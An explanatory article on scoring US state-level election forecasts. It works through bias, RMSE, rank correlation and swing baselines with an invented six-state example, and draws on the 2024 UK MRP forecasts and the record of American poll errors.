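# How to score state-level election forecasts: bias, RMSE, rank correlation, interval coverage and density overlap

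## What does a state-level forecast claim, and what is it scored against?

A state-level election forecast predicts how the vote in each state will divide between the candidates. Forecasters make them mainly for American presidential elections, which are decided by electoral votes rather than the national vote total. Each state holds its own contest for a fixed number of electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. The states tend to move together from one election to the next, so a good national forecast provides most of what a state-level forecast needs. But Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that small departures from the national movement can matter a great deal in a close race, as they did in 2016.

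A state-level forecast normally gives a single best guess for each state and a range of uncertainty around it. Once officials have counted the votes, anyone can score the forecast against the results, though how well it does depends a good deal on which measure they choose.

### Which districts count

Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia, which counts as a state for this purpose, give all their electoral votes to the winner of their popular vote. According to the National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes*, Maine and Nebraska instead give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district, of which Maine has two and Nebraska has three.

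In 2024 Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris in Nebraska by 564,816 votes to 369,995 (State of Nebraska, *Certificate of Ascertainment*, 2024). In the state's 2nd Congressional District, around Omaha, Harris won by 163,541 to 148,905. Trump therefore took four of Nebraska's electoral votes and Harris took one. A forecaster who predicted only the statewide result could have got it exactly right and still assigned one electoral vote to the wrong candidate.

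*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), a study of an AI-run poll of social-media users, scores 54 "electoral college districts": the 48 winner-take-all states, the District of Columbia and the five congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska. The scores are unweighted averages over these districts, so California, with 54 electoral votes, counts as much as the Omaha seat, with one.

### Vote share and margin

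A candidate's vote share is the percentage of all votes that went to that candidate. The margin is the Republican share minus the Democratic share, in percentage points, so a positive margin means a Republican lead. In Nebraska's 2nd District, Trump won 47.0% and Harris 51.6%, a margin of -4.6. Nebraska's statewide margin was +20.6.

An error in a candidate's vote share roughly doubles in the margin. If only two candidates run, the Democratic share is 100 minus the Republican share, so the Republican margin is twice the Republican share minus 100. A forecast that puts the Republican 2 points too high also puts the Democrat 2 points too low, and it misses the margin by 4. With minor candidates, the doubling is only approximate. If a forecast puts the Republican 2 points too high and a third party 2 points too low but gets the Democratic share right, it misses the margin by only 2.

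The same doubling applies to a poll's published margin of error, which describes one candidate's support. Pew Research Center gives the example of a poll with a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points and a Republican lead of 5. The error on the lead is about 6 points, so the true result could be anywhere from a Democratic lead of 1 to a Republican lead of 11. Two published error figures are therefore directly comparable only if they refer to the same quantity, since an average miss of 3 points on vote share and one of 6 points on the margin can describe the same performance.

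Graders mostly use the margin. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five pollsters on six close Senate races in November 2026. Their average errors on the margin ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points. In his example, a survey has the Democrat ahead by 2 in a race that the Democrat wins by 6. Democratic leads are negative here, so the forecast is -2, the result is -6, and the error, forecast minus result, is +4. The survey was therefore 4 points too favourable to the Republican. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that one poll in twenty missed the margin by about 13 points or more. With sampling error alone, that figure would be near 7.

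### Polls, poll averages and forecasts

News coverage often treats polls, averages and forecasts as rival predictions, but they make different claims about election day.

A poll surveys a sample of people over a few days to estimate where the electorate stood on those days. Good Authority's *A poll is a snapshot, not a forecast* (2013) describes forecasting as a second stage, in which an analyst combines polls with other information. Polls also involve some guesswork about the future, because pollsters have to estimate which of their respondents will vote. Roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024).

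A poll average combines many polls into an estimate of current opinion. When the polling publication Strength In Numbers launched its average for the 2026 congressional elections, in *Democrats lead in House generic ballot polls by 2.3 points*, it said the numbers applied if the election "were held today" and the polls "were exactly correct". Neither condition ever quite holds. Averaging reduces random sampling error, but not any error that the polls share, such as a common misjudgement of who will turn out. Wang (2024) makes this point about the 2024 polls in *A final snapshot and House prediction*.

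A forecast predicts the result on election day, so it has to allow for changes in opinion before the vote. The direction of those changes is sometimes predictable. Gelman and colleagues cite the summer of 1988, when a well-informed political scientist could expect the polls to shift towards George H. W. Bush. A reasonable forecast that July should already have included the shift, although a poll average did not need to. A forecast also has to allow for polling error, even on election day. By election day in 2024, polls had 98.5% of the weight in the forecasting site 538's model, which still simulated how far they might miss.

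Forecasters state their results as probabilities. In August 2026, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House, with a median lead of 7 points in the national House vote, plus or minus 5. FiftyPlusOne says this is not a prediction that the Democrats will win.

Strictly speaking, only a forecast predicts the election result. People still grade polls against results, which is slightly unfair even for a poll taken in the last days of a campaign, though less so because opinion has had little time to change. A poll's published margin of error covers sampling error alone, so anyone who reads it as a forecast interval will find it too narrow.

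### MRP

A national sample of a thousand people contains perhaps one or two from Wyoming, too few to estimate the state's vote directly. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) produces estimates for every district from such a sample. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts how a person votes from characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity, income, past vote and home state. "Multilevel" means that the model pulls the estimate for a group with few respondents towards the average of other groups, so that a few odd answers cannot dominate it. The post-stratification step then averages the predictions within each district, using population counts to weight each type of person by their share of the district. If the model puts Republican support at 60% among voters without a college degree and 44% among graduates, a district where 70% of voters lack a degree gets an estimate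 of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 44 = 55.2%, and an evenly split district gets 52%. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of types. Cerina's 2024 poll builds its district estimates this way, as does Cerina and Duch's *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026), a study of the 2020 election. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* places MRP nearer to election forecasts than to polls because so much of the answer comes from the model.

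### From simulated draws to a win probability

The data files for the 2024 forecast by Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, list a margin, an 80% interval and a chance of winning for every state. A forecaster can calculate all three from the predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible result in a state. Forecasters usually store this distribution as a large set of simulated elections, called draws. Cerina's model produced about 500 draws for each poll, and Silver Bulletin ran 40,000.

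A forecast for one district might consist of 500 draws of its margin, sorted from the most Democratic to the most Republican. The median can serve as the point estimate, though some forecasters use the mean. The 90% interval spans the draws that remain after removing the lowest 25 and the highest 25, which are 5% at each end. The share of draws above zero is the Republican's probability of winning. If the draws follow a bell curve centred on -1, with a 90% interval from -6 to +4, about 185 of the 500 lie above zero. The forecast then gives the Republican a 37% chance of winning, although its point estimate has the Democrat ahead.

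The national win probability comes from the same draws. Each draw contains a margin for every district, so the forecaster can add up the electoral votes in each one and count how often each candidate reaches 270. Good Morning America's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* reported that 538's model, using this kind of count, gave Trump a 52-in-100 chance of winning on 30 October 2024. The margins within a draw must be realistically correlated. A candidate who does better than expected in North Dakota will probably do better in South Dakota too, and a simulation that treated the two as unrelated would misjudge the national odds.

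Readers often confuse win probability with vote share, but a candidate with a 60% chance of winning is in a nearly tied race, while 60% of the vote is a landslide. In a simplified example from 2020 by Gelman and colleagues, a forecast gives Joe Biden 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and he needs 51.7% to win the electoral college. His chance of winning is then 87.5%. Lowering the forecast share by half a point reduces that chance to about 82%. Keeping the share at 54% but widening the standard deviation to 3 points reduces it to below 80%.

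A forecast can put a candidate's chance of winning near one half without predicting a close result. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, quotes an analysis from the last week of the 2024 campaign. In that analysis, Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes if the polling error of 2020 recurred. Harris would win all seven and 319 electoral votes if the polls overstated Trump's margin by 4 points everywhere. Trump won 312 to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*.

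Vote margins in some fifty districts give far more evidence for grading a forecast than the winner of a presidential election, which is a single yes-or-no outcome. Gelman and colleagues argue that such outcomes provide little evidence because almost any method predicts a landslide correctly, and calling a near-tie correctly deserves no more credit than calling a coin flip.

### What counts as the truth

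State-level forecasts should be scored against the certified returns. Officials in each state check the count, often audit it, and may recount very close races. The state then certifies the vote by its own deadline (CBS News, *When do states have to certify 2024 election results?*, 2024). Nebraska's governor signed the state's certificate on 2 December 2024, nearly four weeks after the election. Analysts often grade forecasts before certification. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compared House forecasts two days after the vote, when the Democratic seat total was still given as a range of 255 to 260.

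Polls measure how people intend to vote, which differs slightly from certified returns because some people who mean to vote never manage to, or cast ballots that officials reject. Gelman and colleagues judge that in past elections this gap was far too small to move a candidate from 47% to 42% in a state. Certified returns can therefore be treated as the true result when scoring forecasts.

Ballots are secret and officials count them by place, so there is no exact record of how Hispanic voters or people under 25 voted. Exit polls and other surveys provide estimates, but these have errors and gaps. No one ran an exit poll in Virginia in 2024, so Morris (2026) estimated group margins there from the state's 2020 exit poll and the 2024 national one. Small samples also make group estimates imprecise. Pew calculates that a poll of 1,067 people would include about 160 Hispanic respondents, with a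 margin of error of plus or minus 16 points on the difference between two candidates in that group. Because there are no official returns for groups, Cerina compares PoSSUM's group estimates with other polls. A close match shows only that the estimates agree with those polls, which may be wrong in the same direction.

### Five scores and a worked example

Cerina grades the 2024 poll with five scores. Bias measures whether the forecast leans towards one party on average. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how large the misses typically are, whichever party they favour. Rank correlation measures how well the forecast orders the districts from most Democratic to most Republican. Coverage of the 90% interval measures how often the result falls inside the forecaster's stated range. The overlap coefficient measures how far two predictive distributions coincide, for instance one from an AI-run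 poll and one from traditional polls, and can be calculated without an election result.

A small invented election lets us compute the scores by hand. It has six states, two of them close, and three forecasters have published margins for each state.

| State | Result | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -20 | -23 | -14 | -19 |
| 2 | -8 | -11 | -5.6 | -9 |
| 3 | -1 | -4 | -0.7 | 3 |
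| 4 | 2 | -1 | 1.4 | -2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 24 | 21 | 16.8 | 23 |

Forecast A is 3 points too low in every state, as if its polls had reached slightly too many Democrats. Forecast B shrinks each margin to 70% of its true size, so safe states look closer than they are. Statisticians call this attenuation, and MRP models are prone to it because they pull unusual places towards the average. Forecast C is within a point of the result in the four safer states and misses by 4 points in each of the two close ones.

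All three forecasters state a 90% interval of 5 points either side of their estimate. For state 4, Forecast A's interval therefore runs from -6 to +4, and its chance of a Republican win is 37%. This is the same distribution as in the count of 500 draws above.

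## What do bias and RMSE measure, and what do they hide?

Both scores start from the same list of errors, forecast minus result, with one error for each district. Bias is the plain average of that list:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − result)

Here n is the number of districts and Σ means adding up over all of them. RMSE squares each error, averages the squares, and takes the square root at the end to get back to percentage points:

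RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (forecast − result)² ]

Forecast A in the invented election has an error of -3 in all six states, so its bias is -3 and its RMSE is 3. Forecast C has errors of +1, -1, +4, -4, +1 and -1. These sum to zero, so its bias is zero, but their squares sum to 36, so its RMSE is the square root of 36/6, or about 2.45.

Forecast B's errors are +6.0, +2.4, +0.3, -0.6, -3.0 and -7.2. It is too Republican in the three Democratic states, by 8.7 points in total, and too Democratic in the three Republican states, by 10.8. B has the worst RMSE of the three forecasts, 4.14, but its bias is only -0.35 because nearly all of the error cancels, so B would look excellent on bias alone.

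### Splitting the RMSE in two

The two scores are linked by an identity. Call the bias b, and write each district's error as b + d, where d is the amount by which that error differs from the average error. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². When we average over the districts, the first term stays b². The middle term disappears, because differences from an average always add up to zero. The last term becomes the average of d², which is the variance of the errors. So:

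RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

The variance here is calculated by dividing by n, whereas many statistics packages divide by n − 1. The identity is 9 = 9 + 0 for A, 17.18 = 0.12 + 17.05 for B (the small mismatch is due to rounding), and 6 = 0 + 6 for C.

If a forecaster publishes only the bias and RMSE, a reader can still work out how much the errors varied between districts. Comparing the two also shows what kind of correction a forecast needs. Adding 3 points to every state would make A perfect, but a uniform shift would only lower B's RMSE from 4.14 to 4.13.

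Many reviews of polls instead report the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. It is 3.0 for A, 3.25 for B and 2.0 for C. The mean absolute error is never larger than the RMSE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size, as in A. A wide gap between them means a few large errors account for much of the RMSE.

### How attenuation arises

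Each of B's errors is -0.3 times the result, so the errors are larger in safer states. In real MRP forecasts, part of this attenuation comes from the "multilevel" step, which pulls estimates towards the average.

*Know your population and know your model* (2019), an introduction to the method, describes the pull as a soft constraint: the model assumes that the group averages follow a bell curve around a common mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest case, where the groups are states and the model knows nothing else about them:

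estimate = w × (state's sample average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

In this formula, n is the number of respondents in the state, σ² is the variance between people within a state, and τ² is the variance between states. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) identifies the same three quantities as determining the amount of shrinkage in MRP.

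A national sample of 1,000 has about 20 people per state. A single vote is either 0 or 100% Republican, so σ is about 50 points. Suppose the states' true Republican shares average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then w is 2,000 / 4,500, or 0.44. A state where the Republican has 53% will be estimated, on average, at 51.3%, a miss of 1.7 points. One where the Republican has 65% will be estimated at 56.7%, a miss of 8.3 points (nearly 17 on the margin). The expected miss is always (1 − w) times the state's distance from the average. With 200 respondents per state, w rises to 0.89 and the miss in the 65% state falls to 1.7 points.

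Partial pooling makes the extreme states look too close, but it lowers the RMSE. The raw average of 20 people has a standard error of about 11 points, while the pooled estimates in this example have a typical error of about 7.5.

A second source of attenuation is more damaging. Cerina points out that a simple model assumes a characteristic such as age or income has the same effect on the vote in every state. The model's forecasts can then differ between states only through their mix of people, which varies less than their votes do. In the earlier MRP example, two districts 20 points apart in education were only 3.2 points apart in the forecast. If people of every type also lean towards the local majority, a model that omits this will make its forecasts too moderate in each party's strongest states.

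### Testing for it

The usual check is to plot each district's result against its forecast and fit a straight line. A forecast with no systematic error gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Forecast A has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 3, the amount by which it is too low in every state. Forecast B has a slope of 1.43 because its margins are 0.7 times the actual margins. Forecast C has a slope of 1.00, so its errors have no such pattern.

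The forecast should go on the horizontal axis. Every forecaster lacks some information about what makes a district unusual, so even good forecasts are less spread out than the results. If we plot the errors against the results, nearly any forecast will seem to understate the differences between districts. With the forecast on the horizontal axis, partial pooling of exactly the right strength gives a slope of 1, even though its forecasts for the most extreme districts look too close. A slope above 1 means that the model pooled more strongly than its data justified, and that spreading the forecasts further apart would have made them more accurate.

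### Reducing it inside the model

One remedy is to let effects differ between places. Cerina's model does this with an interaction between how a person voted in 2020 and how their state voted. Two people who voted for Trump in 2020 can then have different chances of voting for him again, depending on how Republican their state is. Past results are a good guide to where the pull will cause the largest errors, because a party's strongest and weakest states change slowly. The interaction only partly solved the problem, since the poll's RMSE on the margin was 7.3 points over all districts but about 3 in the seven swing states.

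Cerina gives two reasons not to add every possible interaction to a model. Such a model takes too long to fit for frequent updates, and it can fit the peculiarities of an unrepresentative sample. Another approach is to change what the model pulls each estimate towards. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) proposes priors that reflect how the groups are related, to make shrinkage more sensible. With these priors, the estimate for an age group with few respondents draws on the adjacent age groups instead of the whole population. Cerina uses them for age, income and geography.

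### The British forecasts of July 2024

The UK general election of July 2024 was a large public test of MRP. Several companies published estimated vote shares for every party in each of Great Britain's 632 constituencies. Labour won a landslide with about 35% of the vote.

Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, examined the forecast by the polling company Survation, which predicted 470 Labour seats. Labour had won 411 in the results then available. The table gives the errors for the four largest parties, in points of vote share. The first column is the error in the national vote share, and the others are RMSEs over constituencies.

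| Party | National error | Survation's MRP | Uniform swing | MRP rerun with true national shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | +6.0 | 8.36 | 11.34 | 6.30 |
| Conservative | -1.9 | 4.39 | 8.15 | 4.31 |
| Reform UK | -0.2 | 4.34 | 5.98 | 4.41 |
| Liberal Democrat | -1.5 | 5.31 | 6.49 | 5.37 |
| All parties | | 5.55 | 7.61 | 5.08 |

Labour's row is a good test of the identity. If the average error per seat was close to the national error of 6.0, then bias contributed 36 of the 69.9 squared points, and removing it would leave an RMSE of 5.8. For the last column, Hanretty removed most of the bias by reweighting the survey to match the true national shares and running the model again. Labour's RMSE fell to 6.30, fairly close to the calculated 5.8.

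Survation's forecast for Reform UK is a real example of the pattern in Forecast B. It got the party's national share almost exactly right, but was typically off by more than 4 points in individual constituencies and gave the party 15 seats, about ten too many.

Hanretty also plotted results against forecasts and found some attenuation in the original model. The attenuation disappeared in the rerun for the three parties with the most seats but remained for Reform UK and the Greens. Hanretty tentatively concluded that the main error was in the national vote shares, and so in the sample, rather than in how the model distributed votes among constituencies.

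Pollsters had argued about that spread before the vote. Suppose a party falls from 40% to 20% nationally. Under a uniform swing it loses 20 points everywhere, so its share drops from 60% to 40% in one seat and from 15% to an impossible -5% in another. Under a proportional swing it loses half its vote everywhere, so those seats end up at 30% and 7.5%. MRP models predicted a roughly proportional collapse in the Conservative vote, or even steeper losses in the party's strongholds. In *Why is the MRP so variable*, Hanretty described the critics' argument that the models must be wrong because British swings had usually been uniform. Hanretty agreed that past swings had usually been uniform but did not accept that the models must therefore be wrong.

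*Bi_Focal #17*, published by the polling company Focaldata three weeks before the 2024 election, took Electoral Calculus's forecast of 72 Conservative seats and changed only the slope of the losses, keeping the party's national share fixed. A fully proportional swing gave 44 seats, while a slope taken from the local elections gave 84. The error in the national share would be the same in both cases.

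The swing against the Conservatives was proportional rather than uniform. *Why wait for Survation?* (Hanretty, 2024) acknowledged this, along with the failure on vote shares. Consistent with a proportional swing, the Conservative row of the table shows that uniform swing had nearly twice the RMSE of the MRP. The critics did have a point about Survation's model, which Focaldata had found to be outside the historical range for a large party. The model gave the Conservatives 68 seats and uniform swing gave them 195, but they won 121.

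Some companies corrected for attenuation after fitting their models. YouGov (2024) calls its method "unwinding". The algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's constituency shares normally vary, then adjusts the model's simulated shares to match. Such adjustments can be alarmingly large. Focaldata said before the vote that its own version moved the Conservative total by around 40 seats. The company has since switched to a method that takes the spread from the survey data instead of past elections. Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) reports that the new method would have been more accurate for five of the seven main parties.

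*Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*, an independent leaderboard, compared the constituency shares in 14 forecasts. YouGov had the lowest RMSE, at 3.2 points, followed by The Economist at 4.0. Survation's was 4.8, and Savanta came last at 5.8. This is weak evidence for unwinding, because YouGov also overstated Labour by less nationally (4 points, against Survation's 6) and its three projections drew on more than 150,000 respondents. Hanretty thinks unwinding hides faults in the sample, because errors in the national shares and in the spread can partly offset each other in the seat count. To separate the two errors, a company would have to publish the same forecast with and without unwinding.

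Survation's RMSE is 5.55 in one source and 4.8 in the other, probably because the sources differ in what they count as a forecast. The Scottish and Welsh nationalist parties stand only in their own nations. Averaging Hanretty's party figures over the seats where each party could stand gives about 5.5. Counting all eight party groups in every seat lowers this to about 4.8, because it adds errors of zero for cases such as a Scottish party in Kent. RMSEs from different tables therefore can't safely be compared, even for the same forecast.

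Errors can also cancel in seat totals. Britain Predicts, the New Statesman's model, came closest of the 14 forecasts to the number of seats each party won, but it named the wrong winner in about 80 constituencies and its RMSE on vote share was only tenth best.

### Which districts should count most?

An unweighted RMSE squares each error, so it depends most on the states with the largest errors, which under attenuation are the safe ones. In Forecast B, the four safe states contribute 99.6% of the total squared error, although no plausible error there would change who wins.

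The table below shows three ways of scoring the invented election. For the middle column, we assume that half of all voters live in state 1 and a tenth in each of the others. The last column uses only the two close states. Each cell shows the bias and then the RMSE.

| Forecast | All states equal | Weighted by voters | States 3 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -3.00, 3.00 | -3.00, 3.00 | -3.00, 3.00 |
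| B | -0.35, 4.14 | +2.19, 4.97 | -0.15, 0.47 |
| C | 0.00, 2.45 | +0.40, 2.00 | 0.00, 4.00 |

The ranking reverses when only the close states are scored. B goes from worst to best by a wide margin, while C, the best over all six states, becomes the worst. C's errors of +4 and -4 are both in close states, and C predicts the wrong winner in each.

Weighting by voters changes B's bias from slightly pro-Democratic to clearly pro-Republican, because its largest pro-Republican error is in the largest state. If the weights are the votes actually cast, the weighted bias equals the error in the national margin implied by the state forecasts. Weighted bias is therefore the natural choice for judging predictions of the popular vote, but a poor one for the electoral college.

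A score for swing states alone is closest to what most readers of an American forecast care about, but it rests on only about seven states. These should be chosen before the election, since a state that turned out close did not always look close beforehand. Safe states are also useful in a test, because they show whether a model predicts unusual states well or places every state near the middle. It is therefore sensible to publish both the overall and the swing-state RMSE.

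### American state polls in 2016, 2020 and 2024

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reviews the polls after each presidential election. Its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compares state presidential polls from the last two weeks of each campaign with the certified results. It measures errors on the two-party margin and counts them as positive when they favoured the Democrat. The signs are reversed here, so negative still means too Democratic.

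| Year | Number of polls | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 501 | -3.3 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 375 | -4.0 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 291 | -2.6 | 3.0 |

The polls were worst in 2020 by bias but in 2016 by RMSE. More of the 2016 errors were in the Republican's favour, which reduced the bias by offsetting errors in the other direction. In 2024 bias and RMSE are close together, so most of the polls with large errors missed in the same direction.

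Pasek and colleagues report a 2024 RMSE of 4.2 in one table and 4.0 in another. The identity implies that bias accounts for about 40% of the squared error with either figure. A few polls with very large errors inflate the rest. One New Hampshire poll missed by 25.6 points, and removing it would lower the RMSE by about 0.3 points but the mean absolute error by less than 0.1.

The average absolute error of 3.0 was the lowest for state presidential polls since 1944, but some of that improvement comes from where pollsters worked. These averages are over polls, not states, and 190 of the 291 polls were in the seven swing states, where the average absolute error was 2.3. In the other 28 states with polls it was 4.3. Weighting the 35 states equally would give an average of roughly 3.9. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia had no public polls in those two weeks, whereas every state had at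 least one in 2016 and 2020. Even so, polls were significantly more accurate than in 2020 in 19 states and significantly less accurate in only four.

The polls also show something like attenuation. They were more likely to understate Trump in the states he won. Their average had him ahead by 6.8 points in Florida, where he won by 13.1, and by 7.8 in Ohio, where he won by 11.3. In Georgia, which was closer, they had him ahead by 1.6 and he won by 2.2. Within states, polls overstated Democratic support in the most Republican counties and slightly overstated Republican support in the most Democratic ones. Model shrinkage is unlikely to explain this pattern in most of these polls. Pasek and colleagues found that Republicans in Republican areas were under-represented compared with their Democratic neighbours. A slope above 1 can therefore come from who answers the survey, and better modelling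 of the same answers may not remove it.

In *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019) used 1,905 polls from 2004 to 2016 to separate the error shared by a state's polls from the scatter of individual polls. They found much more shared error in 2016 than in the previous three elections, and traced a sizeable part of the increase to undecided voters. In the final week of the 2016 campaign, 5.1% of respondents in national polls were undecided, compared with 3.5% in 2012.

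A forecaster can remove a shared error with a single shift, as with Forecast A, but only if they know its size and direction before the election. The state polls were 1.9 points too Republican in 2012, and correcting for that error in 2016 would have worsened the bias from -3.3 to -5.2. Correcting the 2020 polls for the 2016 error would have left a bias of only -0.7, while correcting the 2024 polls for the 2020 error would have left them 1.4 points too Republican.

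## What does rank correlation add, and why is it almost always high?

Bias and RMSE measure distances in percentage points. Rank correlation ignores the distances and looks only at the order of the districts. To compute Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, we number the districts from most Democratic to most Republican, once by forecast and once by result. For each district, d is the difference between its two ranks. If there are no ties:

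ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The coefficient is 1 if the two orders match and -1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. A forecaster who ordered the districts at random would score 0 on average.

Forecasts A and B both put the six invented states in the right order, so every d is zero and ρ is 1 for both. Forecast C swaps states 3 and 4, so its Σd² is 2 and its ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. B has the worst RMSE of the three but ties with A for the best rank correlation.

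### Why bias and shrinkage do not lower it

A district's rank is one more than the number of districts with a lower forecast, so any change that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves every rank the same. It also leaves ρ the same, because ρ depends only on the ranks. Order is preserved both by adding a constant to every forecast, as A's bias does, and by pulling every forecast the same fraction of the way towards the average, as B's attenuation does.

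In practice, partial pooling can change the order of the states, because it pulls states with fewer respondents more strongly toward the overall average. Suppose the overall Republican average is 50%, and a poll finds 55% in a state with 20 respondents and 53% in a state with 200. With the weights calculated earlier (0.44 and 0.89), the estimates become 52.2% and 52.7%, so the two states swap places in the ranking.

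A forecast can be badly wrong and still rank the states correctly. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), researchers simulated American elections by having language models vote as invented people. As the models supplied more of the detail about these people, the simulated electorate moved left, until every state voted Democratic. That forecast would still have a rank correlation of 1 if it kept the states in their true order from most to least Democratic.

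### Spearman and Pearson

Pearson's coefficient, r, uses the margins themselves. With x for the forecasts, y for the results, and bars for averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on the ranks. Pearson's r is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, so a uniform shift or rescaling doesn't change it either, and A and B again score 1.

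Unlike Spearman's ρ, Pearson's r is sensitive to curvature in the relationship between forecast and actual margins. A forecast of -10, -7, -1, 2, 8 and 11 for the six states is exactly right in the close states but understates the margins in the safest ones, so it has a ρ of 1 and an r of 0.971. Swapping neighbouring states that are only a few points apart also lowers r less than ρ. Forecast C, for example, has an r of 0.984 and a ρ of 0.943.

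The two studies by Cerina use different coefficients. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* reports Pearson's for 2020, while Cerina reports Spearman's for 2024.

### The effect of the range of states

Forecast C ranks the states correctly except that it swaps states 3 and 4. Its ρ is 0.943 over all six states, 0.8 over the middle four, and -1 over the closest two. ρ falls because the narrower comparisons leave out the states that were easy to place.

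A forecast is more likely to put two states in the wrong order when the gap between them is small relative to its errors. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the forecast will reverse two states that are 2 points apart about 36% of the time, but practically never two that are 30 points apart. Most pairs of American states are far enough apart that any reasonable forecast orders them correctly.

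Statisticians call this problem range restriction. For Pearson's coefficient there is a simple approximation. If the errors have standard deviation s and are unrelated to the results, which have standard deviation σ, then:

r ≈ 1 / √(1 + s²/σ²)

If s is 4 points, r is 0.98 when the standard deviation of the results is 20 points, roughly what it is across the whole country, and 0.45 when it is 2 points, as it might be among swing states.

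Scoring only the swing states removes the easy comparisons but leaves very little data. If all 5,040 possible orderings of seven states were equally likely, ρ would be at least 0.786 in absolute value slightly less than 5% of the time, so a forecast's ρ must be about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A forecast that places one state three positions too high but has the others in the right order gets a ρ of 0.786. If that state is four positions too high, ρ drops to 0.643, which is not significant.

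An observed ρ of 0.5 over seven states has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly -0.4 to 0.9. Cerina's 2024 poll had a ρ of 0.97 over all districts but a negative ρ over the swing states. Because ρ is so imprecise with this few states, the negative value is only weak evidence that the poll couldn't order close states.

### The previous result as a baseline

A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing what a forecast that used no polling could have scored. The simplest such forecast is the previous election's result.

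*All together now?* (2024), a blog post published ten days after the election, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.994 between the states' 2020 and 2024 margins, or 0.993 without the District of Columbia. This was the highest for any two successive presidential elections since 1972. The correlation between 1972 and 1976 was only 0.42, and no successive pair passed 0.9 until 1984 and 1988. A forecast that correlated at 0.95 with the result would have been impressive in 1976, but in 2024 its correlation would have been lower than that of a forecast that simply repeated the 2020 results.

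Copying works much less well among the seven swing states. The table gives their official margins and their ranks from most Democratic to most Republican.

| State | 2020 margin | 2024 margin | 2020 rank | 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | -0.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Michigan | -2.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Pennsylvania | -1.2 | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Georgia | -0.2 | 2.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Nevada | -2.4 | 3.1 | 2 | 5 |
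| North Carolina | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Arizona | -0.3 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 |

Here Σd² is 28 and ρ is 0.5. A forecaster could have improved substantially on the 2020 order in these states, but hardly at all across the whole country.

Many forecasts also use the previous election's result. Cerina's model includes each state's 2020 Republican share as a predictor, and some of the prompts gave the language model the 2020 results for the user's state. Part of the 0.97 must come from these past results. Safe states raise the correlation most but get the least attention from forecasters. *What if the polls are right?* (2024) points out that these states have few polls, so their forecasts depend more on modelling choices that are hard to check.

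### Uniform swing and what it leaves unexplained

A better baseline is uniform swing, which adds the same national change to every state's previous result. According to Brookings' *What the nation told us in 2024 state by state*, every state moved towards Trump in 2024, and the national margin moved by about 6 points. Adding 6 points to Trump's 2020 margin in Arizona gives 5.7, close to the actual 5.5. For Wisconsin it gives 5.4, which is 4.5 points too high.

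Adding a constant to every state's forecast changes neither correlation coefficient, so uniform swing scores the same as the unadjusted previous result. Missing the national swing entirely would not lower a forecaster's correlation. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, the uniform-swing baseline for 2020 has a correlation of 0.99, equal to that of the best forecasts. The baseline uses the true national swing, which nobody knew before the election, but this improves only its RMSE, not its correlation.

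A harder test is whether the forecast predicted which states would swing more than average and which less. R² is the share of this non-uniform swing that a forecast explains. For the invented election, suppose the previous results were -21, -11, -1, -2, 9 and 21. The actual swings are then +1, +3, 0, +4, +1 and +3, with an average of +2 and a variance of 2.

Analysts can calculate R² in two ways. They can square the correlation between predicted and actual swings, or they can use the size of the errors:

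R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the actual swings)

| Forecast | Spearman | Pearson | R² from correlation | R² from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.01 | -7.5 |
| C | 0.943 | 0.984 | 0.67 | -2.0 |
| Uniform swing | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

Forecast B has perfect correlations but explains almost none of the swing, because its attenuation is far larger than the differences in swing between states. A negative R² in the last column means the forecast's state-by-state errors were larger than those from assuming uniform swing.

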